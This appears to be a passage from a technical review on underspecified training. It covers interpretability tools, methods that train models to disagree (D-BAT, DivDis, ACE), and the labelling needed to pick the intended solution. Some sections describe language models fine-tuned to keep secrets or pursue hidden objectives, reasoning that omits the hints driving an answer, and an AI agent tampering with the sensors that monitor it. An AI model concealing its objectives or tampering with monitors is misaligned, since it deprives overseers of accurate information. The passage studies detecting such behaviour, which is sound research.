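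*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, the written steps might have led to the answer even though the hint influenced which steps the model took. That may be a fair defence of the reasoning, but a developer still can't tell from the reasoning which cue drove the answer.

Naming a hint is also easier than naming a shortcut learned in training, because the hint is a sentence in the prompt that the model can quote. A model that learned to prefer long answers has no such sentence to quote. Failing to mention hints therefore suggests that a model would also fail to mention its shortcuts, but a model that mentions hints may still leave its shortcuts out.

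### Can a model describe what it learned?

Fine-tuned models can sometimes state what they learned without seeing any examples in the prompt. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) cites models that described their own code as insecure after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) summarises evidence that models can sometimes state learned classification rules, and that training can improve this ability. But according to *Introspection Adapters* (2026), models do this unreliably without such training.

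*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment. Researchers fine-tuned models to make choices by giving randomly chosen weights to different attributes of the options, then asked the models how much weight they gave each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the models' choices (r = 0.54 and 0.50 in two tests). Reports from models without the fine-tuning were almost unrelated to those weights (r = 0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about people's preferences doesn't explain the result. The models also gave their reports in separate conversations, where they could not see their earlier choices.

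A correlation of about 0.5 leaves roughly three quarters of the variation in the reports unexplained. *Can LLMs Introspect?* adds that the models may have learned a fact about their own preferences during fine-tuning and later recalled it. Their reports would then be accurate even though they had not observed how they made a decision.

If a model's report comes from what it remembers of its training examples, it can't show which of two rules the model learned when both fit those examples equally well. "I learned to tell cows from camels" summarizes the 1,000 training photographs well whichever cue the model uses. A more relevant test would train models on cues that always agree, ask each model which cue it uses, and compare its answer with its behavior on inputs where the cues conflict.

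General evidence about whether language models can introspect is mixed. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* found no sign that models have special access to their own linguistic knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted known concepts into a model's activations and asked the model about its internal state. It concludes that models can answer such questions accurately in some circumstances, but that apparent introspection is often an illusion.

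### Tools that read a model's activations

Other tools read a model's activations directly, so they don't depend on the model's own account. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. Researchers tested this oracle on models fine-tuned to keep a secret. Although it was trained only on simpler tasks, it recovered the secrets better than every other interpretability tool in the comparison. On two of three tests, it also did at least as well as the best methods that question the model through prompts.

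An oracle's failure to mention a cue doesn't show that the cue is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes models that were fine-tuned to use a hidden word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without revealing it. Training oracles on the activations of those same models could make the oracles worse at reporting the word, rather than better.

Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations without anyone having to ask about a particular concept. As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains, one language model turns an activation into a written description, another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description, and training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. The descriptions can reveal concepts that researchers did not expect, but they also include false claims about the text that the original model had read, and further training does not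 make these less frequent.

Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training made the descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. A different training objective kept the improvement and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows how a useful description of an activation can still mislead. In its tests, another model used each description to compare a true account of the activation with a false one. When the false account described a different activation, the true one won all 320 comparisons. When the false account was a fluent version of the true one with one, two or four false claims, the true one won only 56% to 64% of the time, little better than chance. For the cow photographs, we often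 need to check a single claim, such as whether the model relied on the animal or the grass.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether these descriptions show that a hint misled a model. Using activations from several layers and positions improved the results. Results on all of their tests improved early in training, but some got worse as training continued, so the reconstruction score does not reliably indicate when a tool is ready to use.

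Tools can also find planted objectives. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers gave two models three hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active when the models pursued an objective than on control prompts. Some features responded to text that named the objective directly, and suppressing them reduced the behaviour from 100% of cases to none. But the researchers knew which activations to compare only because they already knew which prompts triggered each objective.

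*AuditBench* (2026) tests tools on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, using AI agents as investigators. The tools sometimes uncovered relevant evidence that the agents failed to use, much as people in Adebayo's study failed to use heatmaps. Results also varied with how researchers trained the behaviour into the models. *AuditBench* warns that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, because fine-tuning may change only a few parts of a model.

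### Removing a cue by hand

A tool can detect a cue in a model's activations even if the cue doesn't affect the model's answers. Walker, Humayun and colleagues point out in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) that later layers may discard the cue. For example, one layer might represent grass and sand backgrounds differently, but if the next layer multiplies that difference by zero, the background can't affect the output. Researchers can test whether a cue matters by removing it and seeing whether the answers change.

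*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) describes SHIFT, a method that changes which solution a classifier follows by removing some of the features it uses. The classifier was trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the labels fitted both profession and gender. Marks and colleagues identified 67 sparse-autoencoder features that affected the classifier's answers, then set to zero the ones that a person judged irrelevant to profession.

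On a balanced set of biographies, the edited classifier hardly depended on gender. It did about as well as one edited by removing the 55 features that most affected gender predictions on that set. The person achieved this without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors.

Later work has made parts of the method faster. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the person with a language model or with a procedure that selects features using gender labels. That procedure works only if someone has already identified gender as the problem. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT, but people still pick the gender-related features by hand.

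Gender is a familiar cue that people can easily recognise in a list of features. SHIFT would be harder to use if the shortcut were spread over many features or if nobody could tell what a feature represented. It also relies on a person to judge which features are irrelevant to the task, because the labels fit both profession and gender. If the task had been to predict gender, the 67 features and the labels would have been the same, but the person would have had to remove the profession features instead.

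### What an explanation leaves undecided

An explanation describes the solution that one model learned, not the others that its training data allowed. In the collages of Teney and colleagues, a correct heatmap of an ordinary network would highlight the digit, but it would not show that the clothing, house number and vehicle also predicted the label. If a cow classifier's heatmap highlights the animal, that is evidence only about that classifier. Training again with a different random seed might produce a classifier that relies on the background, so developers would need to check each new version. Heatmaps can help a developer choose between two solutions, but only after someone has trained a model that learned each one.

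An explanation can expose a shortcut without showing whether a better solution fits the labels equally well. If a heatmap shows that a classifier detects collapsed lungs from the chest drain, a developer still has to hide the drains, retrain the classifier and see whether its accuracy falls.

Someone must also decide whether the learned solution is the intended one. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that played a video game of pinball and found that its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. The network scored points by repeatedly nudging the table so that the ball kept crossing a switch. The heatmap would be the same whether the aim was a high score in the video game, where this strategy works well, or good play on a real pinball machine, which would soon end the game.

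People can supply this judgement after seeing an explanation, or earlier by marking the part of each image that justifies its label. Either way, they need to know which cues are relevant. If a heatmap highlights a patch of lung that no radiologist associates with disease, the network may be using a new sign of illness or a flaw in one hospital's scanner. People can't tell which from the heatmap alone, but they might be able to from X-rays of the same patients taken on another scanner.

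## Can training models to disagree reveal the alternatives?

An explanation shows only the solution that one model learned, and retraining with a new random seed often produces the same solution again. Several methods therefore train multiple models on the same labels while training them to differ from each other. On the cow and camel photographs, a first model might learn the background. A second model that must also get all 1,000 labels right, but is penalized for resembling the first, may learn the animal instead. A person can then look at the inputs on which the models disagree. Someone who sees that one model classified a cow on sand as "camel" and the other as "cow" can guess what each model uses, even if they had never thought about backgrounds.

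These methods minimise a sum of the form

error on the labels + α · similarity between the models,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. If α is too small, the models learn the same solution. If it is too large, they sacrifice accuracy on the labels in order to differ. The methods disagree mainly about how to measure similarity.

### A demonstration with tanks

In an old machine learning story, a program trained to spot tanks hidden in forests learned to recognise the weather instead, because the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and the ones without tanks on overcast days. The story is apocryphal, but Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated it for Aligned AI, a company that was developing the method as a product. They fine-tuned an image model on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days.

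The classifier perfectly separated the 30 training images shown. It was then tested on unlabelled images in which brightness and the presence of a tank were less closely correlated. Among 30 of these, more than half of the images it rated most tank-like had no tank.

Next, the company's program produced a second classifier that fitted the same labels. Leask and colleagues picked the unlabelled images on which the two classifiers disagreed most. They report that the two most extreme images, one for each direction of disagreement, were enough to show how the classifiers differed. The second classifier detected tanks and sorted the unlabelled images correctly.

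The demonstration illustrates the procedure well but is weak evidence that it works in general. Aligned AI gave no accuracy figures or technical details, and was inviting people to sign up as testers. The team had also planted the shortcut, so they knew what to look for in the disputed images.

### Making models respond to different changes

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, compare models by their input gradients, which measure how a model's score responds to a slight change in each part of the input. For two models g₁ and g₂ and a training example h, their penalty is

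∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Training adds up this penalty over all pairs of models and all training examples.

For example, the earlier linear model for cows had weights (t, 1 − t, 0) for shape, grass and sand. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so two models with t = 1/2 have a penalty of 1/2. If one model uses only shape (t = 1) and the other uses only grass (t = 0), the penalty is 0.

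The gradients at the training examples affect predictions elsewhere. Close to a training example, a model's score is roughly its score on that example plus the gradient times the change in the input. The labels fix the score on the example for every model, but if the gradients differ, the predictions diverge as the input moves away from the training data. The method therefore needs no target data.

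Teney and colleagues tested it on the collages described earlier, in which a digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle each predict the label. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each collection when only one of the four cues still predicts the label.

| Collection | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 models, different seeds only | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
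| 8 models with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 models with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 models with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Trained with only that cue available | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Training with the penalty revealed all four cues, and each model usually specialised in one of them. Changing the random seed 32 times revealed only one cue. Four standard ways of regularising a network, such as randomly switching off units during training, never raised accuracy on any of the other three above 55%.

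The experiment used test labels to find the best model for each cue. A developer without such labels would have to examine the models, and 96 models form 4,560 pairs that might disagree. Teney and colleagues deliberately leave choosing a model to a later step. They warn that training too few models can produce one that mixes intended and unintended cues, while training too many can split the intended solution across several models.

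The benefit was smaller on photographs of human activities. The training pictures showed each activity in a typical place, such as climbing on rock, and the test pictures showed it elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. The best of 64 models scored 67.1% with the penalty and 64.9% without it. Teney and colleagues point out that the same pictures and labels would work equally well for training a model to recognise places.

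Two models can also satisfy the penalty without being usefully different, if their gradients differ only for changes that natural photographs rarely show, such as the isolated pixels mentioned earlier. In 2022, Teney and colleagues added a second penalty for sensitivity to such changes, which reduced the number of models needed. The program uses unlabelled images, ideally similar to those it will later process, to learn which changes are natural.

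### Demanding opposite answers

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, measure similarity by the models' answers to unlabelled target data. Their method, D-BAT, trains the first model in the ordinary way. It then trains a second to fit the same labels while giving the opposite answers on the target data. If the first model gives a target photograph probability p of being a cow and the second gives it q, the penalty is

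−log( p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q ).

The expression in the large brackets is the probability that the models would disagree if each chose an answer at random with these probabilities. Suppose the first model gives "cow" a probability of 0.95 for a picture of a camel on grass. The penalty, using natural logarithms, is about 2.4 if the second model also gives 0.95, but only about 0.1 if it gives 0.05.

Pagliardini and colleagues justify this by considering the worst case. The right answers on the target data are unknown, but Pagliardini and colleagues assume that at least one solution is right on both the training and the target data. The first model's error on the target data can then be no larger than its greatest disagreement there with any solution that fits the training labels. D-BAT looks for the solution that disagrees most with the first model, so that the two models cover more of the possibilities.

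They also prove a result for two yes-or-no cues that always agree in training. If the first model uses one cue and the target data include the combinations missing from training, the second model will use only the other cue. In the cow example, the target data would have to include cows on sand and camels on grass.

The next table gives the accuracy of the better of the two models. The last column gives results with unlabelled data from somewhere other than the test setting.

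| Training data | Ordinary training | D-BAT, data from the test setting | D-BAT, other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit joined to clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit joined to vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Camelyon17 (tumours) | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested |

In the task that joined digits to vehicles, the other data replaced the cars and trucks with animals and other objects. Most of the benefit disappeared, even though the digits still varied independently of the images they were joined to. On Camelyon17, most of the benefit remained when the other data came from a different new hospital. D-BAT made little difference on Office-Home, where the better model scored 51.1%, compared with 50.4% for ordinary training.

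A second model can also disagree without using a new cue. Suppose all the target photographs come from a camera that leaves visible noise. The rule "follow the background, but reverse the answer if the picture is noisy" fits every training label and disagrees with the background classifier on every target photograph, without using any information about the animal. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which arises whenever distinguishing the two sets of data is easier than learning another cue.

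### Demanding unrelated answers

The method of Lee and colleagues, DivDis, doesn't ask for opposite answers, because a model that simply reverses another's answers still uses the same cue. It asks instead for statistical independence, so that knowing one model's answer to a target input gives no information about the other's. DivDis trains a single network that ends in several heads, which are classifiers that share the same internal features. It minimises

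Σᵢ L_label(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ),

where fᵢ is head number i, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the second and third terms.

The label term, L_label, is the usual classification error on the training data. It makes every head fit the labels.

The second term, L_MI, is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the target data:

L_MI = Σ P(a, b) · log( P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b)) ).

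The sum runs over all pairs of answers. P(a, b) is how often the first head answers a while the second answers b, and P(a) and P(b) are how often each head gives that answer regardless of the other. If the heads are independent, P(a, b) equals P(a)·P(b), so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero.

Suppose the target data contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. The first head always predicts the animal from the background. The table shows the mutual information between the first head and each of four possible second heads, using natural logarithms.

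| Second head | Share of target photographs where the heads agree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the background | 100% | 0.69 |
| Reverses the background answer | 0% | 0.69 |
| Follows the animal | 50% | 0 |
| Always answers "cow" | 50% | 0 |

The term correctly penalises a head that copies or reverses the first head's answers. But it is zero for a head that answers "cow" to every target photograph, because a constant answer is independent of the first head's answers.

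The third term, L_reg, rules out that case. It compares the share of target inputs that a head puts in each class with an expected share, which developers can take from the training labels. If they expect half cows, a head that always answers "cow" has a penalty of 0.69, while a head that classifies by the animal has a penalty of zero. Developers therefore need a rough idea of how common each class is in the target data, although Lee and colleagues found that the exact setting did not matter much.

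In the two-dimensional task, every training point has coordinates of opposite sign. DivDis with 20 linear heads covered the whole range of boundaries that fit the labels. In a three-dimensional version, independently trained models all used a similar mixture of the coordinates.

In the selection stage, the program adds up the differences between the heads' predictions for each target input. People label the inputs with the largest totals, and the program keeps only the head that gets the most of them right. People can also label a random sample in advance, but the heads will all agree on many of those inputs.

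Lee and colleagues also propose comparing the heads' heatmaps on the training data, which requires no target labels. In one image that joined a digit and a vehicle, one head's heatmap highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the vehicle. A person who knows that the vehicle matters can choose the second head.

### Results on Waterbirds and joined images

Sagawa and colleagues created Waterbirds in 2020 by pasting cut-out photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. In training, about 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. In the test data, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water.

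Lee and colleagues' completely correlated version has no mismatched birds in training. For target data, they used the original validation images, which contain all four combinations of bird and background. They hid their labels while training the heads. Each method in the table had two models or heads.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 34.8% |
| Plain ensemble with DivDis's selection stage | 36.0% |
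| Input-gradient method of Teney and colleagues (2021) | 33.4% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing between ordinary models hardly helped because neither was good, so the benefit came from training the heads to differ. The comparison is less informative about the input-gradient method, which doesn't use target data and which Teney and colleagues designed for much larger collections of models.

With four labels from the target data, DivDis did better than two methods that used 128. One added the labelled examples to its training data, and the other trained a network in the ordinary way and then retrained the last layer on those examples. But DivDis also used unlabelled target images, so the number of labels was not the only difference.

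On the images that joined a digit and a vehicle, DivDis scored over 75% when the vehicle was the intended cue, while ordinary training and two methods designed to resist shortcuts scored about 50%. As Lee and colleagues added more training images with mismatched halves, the methods' results became similar.

DivDis is less impressive on CelebA, where the unmodified training data contain exceptions. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, whether or not developers used group labels to tune it. JTT, which gives more weight to examples that an ordinary model gets wrong, reached 81.1% when tuned with those labels but only 40.6% without them.

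### How much depends on the target data?

D-BAT and DivDis both need target data in which the cues sometimes conflict, but they suit different amounts of conflict. Benoit and colleagues show this on the two-dimensional task, assuming that the intended rule is "x1 is positive" and that the first model has learned "x2 is negative". They vary how often the two rules agree on the target data and work out which rule the second model would learn. To make DivDis comparable with D-BAT, they train its heads one after the other.

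| Target data | Second rule from D-BAT | Second rule from sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| The cues always conflict | x1 is positive (intended) | x1 is greater than x2 |
| The cues are unrelated | x2 is positive | x1 is positive (intended) |

When the cues always conflict, the intended rule gives the opposite answer to the first rule at every target point, which is what D-BAT trains for. DivDis instead trains the rules to agree half of the time, so it learns a diagonal boundary that mixes the two coordinates.

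When the cues are unrelated, the intended rule agrees with the first rule on half of the target points, which suits DivDis. D-BAT still trains the models to disagree everywhere, including on points just like those in the training data. In this idealised result, its second rule is the exact reverse of the first and would mislabel every training point, because the pressure to disagree has overridden the labels.

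Experiments on the joined digits and vehicles followed the same pattern. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the target data moved away from each method's ideal. Adjusting the strength of the penalty or the number of solutions did not make up for the loss. If the digit and vehicle always agree in the target data too, both methods do no better than chance, because disagreement on those images cannot separate the digit from the vehicle.

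Developers have to know how often the cues conflict in the target data to choose between D-BAT and DivDis, but those who need these methods may not know what the cues are. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating how often the cues conflict and combining the two methods' penalties accordingly, or collecting target data with a suitable mixture of cases where the two agree and cases where they conflict.

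### Do more solutions help?

Benoit and colleagues prove that variety alone guarantees very little, even with many more than two solutions. With n target inputs and two classes, there can be 2n − 1 solutions that all fit the training labels, with any two agreeing on at most half of the target inputs and none correct on more than half.

Training models to disagree does not guarantee that any of them will find the intended solution. Suppose two target photographs both show cows, and three models answer (cow, camel), (camel, cow) and (camel, camel). Each pair of models disagrees on at least one photograph, but no model labels both correctly. These methods therefore rely on the network's inductive bias to make the intended solution one of the easier ones to find.

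That explains the drop of up to 20 points when Benoit and colleagues switched to the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining. No combination was best on both Office-Home and the completely correlated version of Waterbirds. Accuracy on ImageNet did not help identify a good combination, and the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy did badly in every case.

The best network can also change with the target data. Benoit and colleagues kept the training data fixed and built two sets of target data for D-BAT. On one, a simple feed-forward network scored 89.2% and a ResNet 56.7%. On the other, the feed-forward network scored 55.4% and the ResNet 77.0%. They designed the data to produce this reversal, so the effect may be weaker on ordinary data.

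Increasing the number of solutions did not close these gaps. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% whether it trained two, three, four or five models. DivDis stayed between 48% and 52%, and its performance fell when it used as many as 64 heads. These figures assume that the best solution is always chosen, so none of the solutions was good enough.

On the collages, by contrast, Teney and colleagues found that larger collections of models recovered more of the neglected cues. But the collages were designed with four cues, while Waterbirds has two obvious ones. Extra solutions help only if there is another useful cue and the network can find it.

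### Disagreeing on only some inputs

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, a method that trains two heads to disagree confidently on some of the target inputs without pushing them to disagree on the rest. Developers set a lower bound on how often the cues conflict, so they don't need to know the exact rate.

The program goes through the target data in batches. In each batch, it looks for the k inputs that the heads rate as most likely to be a "cow" for the first head and a "camel" for the second. It finds another k for the reverse combination. The simplified loss for the two groups, A and B, is

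(1/N) · [ Σ_A ( −log p₁(cow) − log p₂(camel) ) + Σ_B ( −log p₁(camel) − log p₂(cow) ) ],

where N is the number of inputs in the batch, and p₁ and p₂ are the two heads' probabilities. The number k is N times the lower bound for that direction of disagreement, rounded down. Training adds this loss, with a chosen weight, to the error on the labels.

Suppose 1,000 target photographs include 50 cows on sand and 50 camels on grass, with the other 900 split equally between cows on grass and camels on sand. D-BAT pushes the heads to disagree on all 1,000. DivDis pushes their answers to be statistically independent, which means disagreeing on 500 if each head answers "cow" and "camel" equally often. ACE, with a lower bound of 4% in each direction, pushes for at least 40 disagreements in each direction. An animal head and a background head already disagree on 50 in each direction, so they can satisfy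 ACE without changing any answers.

ACE also rewards confident answers, whereas DivDis's heads can satisfy its independence term by both giving every target photograph a 50% chance of being a cow.

Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of rules minimises ACE's loss whenever the lower bounds are no higher than the true rates of conflict. The correct pair minimises D-BAT's penalty only if the cues conflict on every target input, and DivDis's only at the one conflict rate that makes the cues independent. This agrees with the two-dimensional results of Benoit and colleagues. But other pairs may minimise ACE's loss equally well, so the proof doesn't guarantee that training finds the correct one.

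The main experiments used six datasets with complete correlations, including Waterbirds and the joined images, and varied how often the cues conflicted in the target data. ACE did better than D-BAT and DivDis when its lower bound on the rate of conflict was correct and fairly close to the true rate.

Daniels and colleagues also tested the methods on the original Waterbirds dataset, where the training data contain exceptions. The last column shows how well the second head classified backgrounds, which matters because the disputed photographs are easiest to interpret when each head follows a single cue.

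| Method | Average accuracy on birds | Worst-group accuracy on birds | Average accuracy on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 70.9% | 90.7% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 53.9% | 74.0% |
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 51.1% | 63.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 33.1% | 68.7% |

With the higher bound, ACE produced a much cleaner background classifier than DivDis. But ACE's lead in worst-group accuracy is small compared with the variation between DivDis runs (a standard deviation of 8.1 points). D-BAT's average accuracy is far below the 88.7% that Pagliardini and colleagues reported, which suggests that its performance depends heavily on tuning.

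The table shows how much the lower bound affects ACE. To choose it without target labels, Daniels and colleagues trained with a range of bounds and looked for the highest one that did not make the combined validation loss much worse. They describe their cut-off as ad hoc because they set it after seeing the true rates and test results. Performance also depended on whether they set separate bounds for the two directions of disagreement. In their version of CelebA, for example, almost all the conflicts go in one direction.

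Even with a good bound, the heads may disagree because of an irrelevant property of the target data, as with the noisy camera. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Aligned AI partly funded their work, and Armstrong and Gorman, who helped write the tank demonstration, are co-authors.

ACE was also applied to measurement tampering, where an AI agent may interfere with the sensors that monitor its work. In one benchmark, the sensors are meant to show whether a diamond is still in its vault. In the trusted training data, the sensors are always right, so "the diamond is there" and "the sensors report that it is there" fit the labels equally well. About 10% of the positive readings in the untrusted data are fake.

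ACE separated real from fake readings almost as well as the best existing method, with an AUC within 0.01 of that method's 0.985. That method looks for sensors that contradict one another, but ACE doesn't need such contradictions. On a second benchmark, built from generated stories, ACE did better than DivDis and two simpler methods but worse than the best method.

### What do the disputed inputs show?

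Disagreement between ordinary models after retraining is good evidence that the labels fit more than one solution. It is weaker evidence when the models were trained to disagree, because a large network can fit every training label and still give almost any pattern of answers on the target data. Such training can therefore produce an alternative even for a well-specified task, and the alternative is informative only if it follows some recognisable cue.

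In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) found that D-BAT and DivDis hardly made models differ at the scale of ImageNet. On slightly damaged photographs, five D-BAT models gave an average of 1.04 different answers per picture, compared with 1.09 for a plain ensemble. All the methods trained only the last two layers of a pretrained network, which may have limited how much the models could differ.

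Their own method, SED, needs no separate target data. It encourages models to disagree on training examples that the group finds difficult. In one version, five models gave five different answers to almost every damaged photograph. But they did the same on ordinary validation photographs, where at most one of the five answers can be right. A person can't use disagreement this widespread to identify which inputs are ambiguous.

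Another, more selective version averaged 1.36 answers on ordinary photographs and 4.68 on pictures of plants outside ImageNet's categories. SED would still be of little use on the cow and camel data, because a background classifier can easily classify all of those photographs.

Rubinstein and colleagues also show the five pictures that caused the most disagreement in a collection of drawings and other artwork. One is a cowboy hat in the style of a comic, which some models labelled "comic book", and here it is ambiguous what the label should describe. In the other four, the models confused similar things, such as a sea lion with an otter or a great white shark with a killer whale. Defining the task more clearly would not help there, because people already agree on the right answer.

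A person looking at disputed inputs has to make this distinction, and may get it wrong. When Johnson and colleagues showed students groups of a model's errors, only about half of the descriptions the researchers could check were correct. Comparing two models should be easier, because their answers show which pictures each model treats alike. But the accuracy figures for D-BAT, DivDis and ACE come from labelled test data and don't measure how often people can identify an unfamiliar cue by looking at the pictures.

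## What further information settles which solution is meant?

Comparing an animal classifier with a background classifier on a photograph of a cow on sand shows how they differ, but to choose between them, a developer also has to know which one the people who set the task want. With two candidate solutions, one yes-or-no answer is enough. People can give it by labelling a photograph, recording where it came from, editing it, marking the part that matters or writing an instruction.

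### Labels on disputed inputs

When two solutions disagree on an input, a label for that input matches only one of them. For example, if a reliable annotator labels a photo of a cow on sand "cow", a classifier that relies on the background no longer fits the data.

Suppose two solutions disagree on a share p of the inputs. Annotators who label randomly chosen inputs need 1/p labels on average to reach an input on which the solutions disagree. For a 95% chance of reaching at least one, they need ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) labels, rounded up.

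| Share of disputed inputs | Average labels to reach one | Labels for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 29 |
| 2% | 50 | 149 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 0% (complete correlation) | never | never |

A developer who already has both solutions can avoid most of this labeling by sending annotators only the inputs on which the solutions disagree, as in DivDis's selection stage. One clean label is then enough, however rare those inputs are. On the images that join digits and vehicles, Lee and colleagues needed only one label to pick the better head.

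If annotators make mistakes 10% of the time, a single label picks the wrong solution 10% of the time. A majority vote of three labels is wrong 2.8% of the time, and a vote of nine about 0.09%, provided the mistakes are independent. If unclear guidelines lead every annotator to label the scenery, a vote of nine is no more reliable than a single label.

Real solutions also make mistakes of their own, so a disputed input may happen to be one that the better solution gets wrong. Lee and colleagues prove that the following number of randomly chosen target labels is enough to find the best of N solutions with probability at least 1 − δ:

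m = 2·ln(2N/δ) / Δ²,

where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best solution and the second best. For two solutions and 95% confidence, m is 36 if the gap is 50 percentage points and about 22,000 if it is 2 points. The second figure is very cautious. If the better solution never made a mistake, the 149 labels in the table would do.

Labels can only be used to choose among solutions that have already been found. Lee and colleagues trained two heads to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, where chest drains are a shortcut, and used 16 target labels to choose between them. The chosen head's AUC was 0.737 for patients without a drain, compared with 0.717 for ordinary training, and 0.902 for patients with one, compared with 0.904. The gap between the two groups narrowed, but the head still did much worse on patients without a drain. The researchers also had to know about drains beforehand,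 because they balanced the unlabelled images so that half showed one.

### Letting a program choose what to label

Active learning doesn't require two finished solutions. A program trains a model on a few labelled examples, uses the model to pick unlabelled examples for people to label, and then trains again with the new labels. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tested whether this finds the examples that separate rival cues. Their program picked the examples on which the model was least confident, meaning those with the lowest value of

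maxᵢ p(yᵢ | x),

the probability of the model's preferred answer. A classifier that is 51% sure of "waterbird" would send that photograph to an annotator before one that it was 99% sure about.

On Waterbirds, active learning started from 40 labelled photographs and added 320 more, five at a time. The pool was the original training data, which includes a few birds on the wrong background. The table compares active learning with labelling the same number of random examples. The last column shows how many times fewer labels active learning needed to match the final accuracy of random labelling.

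| Dataset | What changes between training and test | Gain in accuracy | Saving in labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background no longer matches the bird | 11 points | 5 times |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | New camera locations | 9 points | 1.8 times |
| Treeperson (is a person present?) | Buildings no longer go with people | 2 points | 1.6 times |
| Amazon reviews | New reviewers | 1 point | 1.3 times |

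Most of the gain on Waterbirds came from birds on mismatched backgrounds, where accuracy rose by 25 points on average. The program selected many more of these photographs for labelling than random sampling would have, without any instruction about backgrounds. In a smaller experiment with 96 labels, repeated from twelve starting sets, active learning reached 85.6% and random labelling 69.9%. But the gain was only 2 points on Treeperson, which uses unedited photographs and also has a strong false cue, since 90% of its training photographs with people contain a building.

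Active learning helped only when the network was pretrained. Otherwise it was no better than random labelling and sometimes worse. On Waterbirds, active learning with an untrained network selected too many photographs with water in the background, whichever bird they showed. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks already represent birds and backgrounds in a way that lets a linear classifier separate them. Their evidence is modest. A linear classifier identified the combination of bird and background 40.2% of the time from a pretrained network's features and 31.1% from an untrained network's, compared with 25% for guessing.

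Other studies disagree about how far the benefit of pretraining extends. *Plex* (2022) found that pretrained models did much better at active learning on four standard image collections, including ImageNet. *Towards General and Efficient Active Learning* (2021) found that using a pretrained network to select CIFAR-10 images for an older method, Learn-Loss, usually made the results worse. But a different network then learned from those images, starting from scratch, and images that are informative for a pretrained model may not be for an untrained one.

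Active learning also failed in two of Tamkin and colleagues' preliminary tests, on tumour images from Camelyon17 and on satellite photographs, where it did no better than random labelling or did worse. They suspect that the pretraining images were too different from these images. A more basic problem is that a model can be confident about a disputed input. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, networks were about as confident about a zero above a truck as about a zero above a car, so a program that selects inputs with low confidence would not favour the mismatched image. Such a program also can't select a kind of photograph that is missing from the pool, so it would not help with the 1,000 cows and camels.

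### Group and environment labels

Instead of adding new examples, people can add information about the examples they have. A group label records the unintended cue, such as "cow on sand". Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, uses these labels to minimise the average error in the worst group:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ),

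where θ stands for the model's weights and L_g is the average error in group g.

In the earlier example with 50 exceptions among 1,000 photographs, the background classifier is wrong on 5% of all the photographs but on 100% of the exceptions. Suppose an animal classifier is wrong on 6% of every group. Ordinary training selects the background classifier because 5% is less than 6%, while group DRO compares each classifier's error on its worst group, 100% and 6%, and selects the animal classifier.

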